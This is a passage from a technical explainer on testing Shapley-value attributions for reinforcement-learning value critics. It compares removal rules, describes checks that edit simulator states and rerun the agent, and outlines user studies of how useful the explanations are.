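The removal rule also affects whether comparing retrained critics can expose approximation errors. Conditional attributions have the same kind of guarantee as ManifoldShap. If two critics differ by at most 0.1 on every recorded state, their exact conditional attributions differ by at most 0.2, so a larger gap would point to an error in the approximation. Interventional attributions have no such limit, so a large gap between them need not indicate an error.

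### Trying several removal rules

Computing both interventional and conditional attributions can refute a claim that a feature is important under every method of filling in the missing features. If the results differ, the conditional attribution may include credit for information the feature carries about another feature, or the interventional attribution may rely on impossible states. Examining the estimates for individual coalitions and the filled-in states behind them can help distinguish these causes.

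Agreement between the rules is weaker evidence, because errors at impossible states can cancel. The earlier critic returned 1,000 for both impossible states, and its errors cancelled. They would have shown up only in the estimates for the separate coalitions.

One can run the same test with different comparison states, such as those from older and more recent runs.

### Editing the state and running the agent

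In many reinforcement learning simulators, a researcher can change one part of the state, let the agent continue from there and measure the return. This directly tests a claim that the agent would do better if, say, its vehicle were going faster. Explanations of loan decisions or medical diagnoses usually can't be checked this way.

The critic's estimate, the agent's next action and the average return are all worth recording before and after the edit. Suppose raising the speed from 6 to 7 lowers the estimate by 1. If the average return also falls by 1, the critic's estimate of the effect of the change is correct. If the return stays the same, the critic's estimate is wrong for at least one of the two states. If the agent brakes at 7 but not at 6, part of the effect on the return may come from the braking.

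Returns are noisy, so this can take many runs. If their standard deviation is 5, the difference in mean return has a standard error of 0.25 after 800 independent runs from each state. Using the same random events in both sets of runs, where the simulator allows it, can reduce the number needed. The agent should follow the policy whose returns the critic was trained to predict. Otherwise, a critic trained on an agent that sometimes explores at random could look wrong only because the tested agent doesn't explore.

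The edit has to produce a state that can exist. Moving an obstacle may require changing its position, its distance from the vehicle and every stored frame that shows it. A simulator can't load a pendulum with the cosine of one angle and the sine of another, so this method can't test whether the critic's estimate for such a state is right.

An edit also cannot show that an attribution is wrong. In the earlier example, the speed's attribution of +1 is correct for both critics, although the same edit raises one critic's estimate and lowers the other's. The edit can show that it is wrong to infer from a positive attribution that a change will be beneficial.

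### Testing explanations on people

These checks don't show whether an explanation helps anyone. Beechey and colleagues call for user studies based on actual uses of SVERL, and for tools to present attributions and test the hypotheses people form from them. They also note that attributions for many separate states and actions are hard to take in.

A study of value attributions could ask participants to predict things that researchers can measure, such as how the critic's estimate would change after an edit, what the agent would do next and how much return it would collect. Researchers should score each type of prediction separately, because an explanation might improve predictions of the estimate but worsen predictions of the agent's behaviour. A comparison group would see the state and the estimate but no attributions.

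The Taxi error suggests a further comparison, in which some participants receive attributions with two features swapped. If they found the explanation as convincing as others found the correct one, their satisfaction would be weak evidence of its quality. If they also predicted the critic's estimates as well as the others did, the correct attributions would not have helped with that task.
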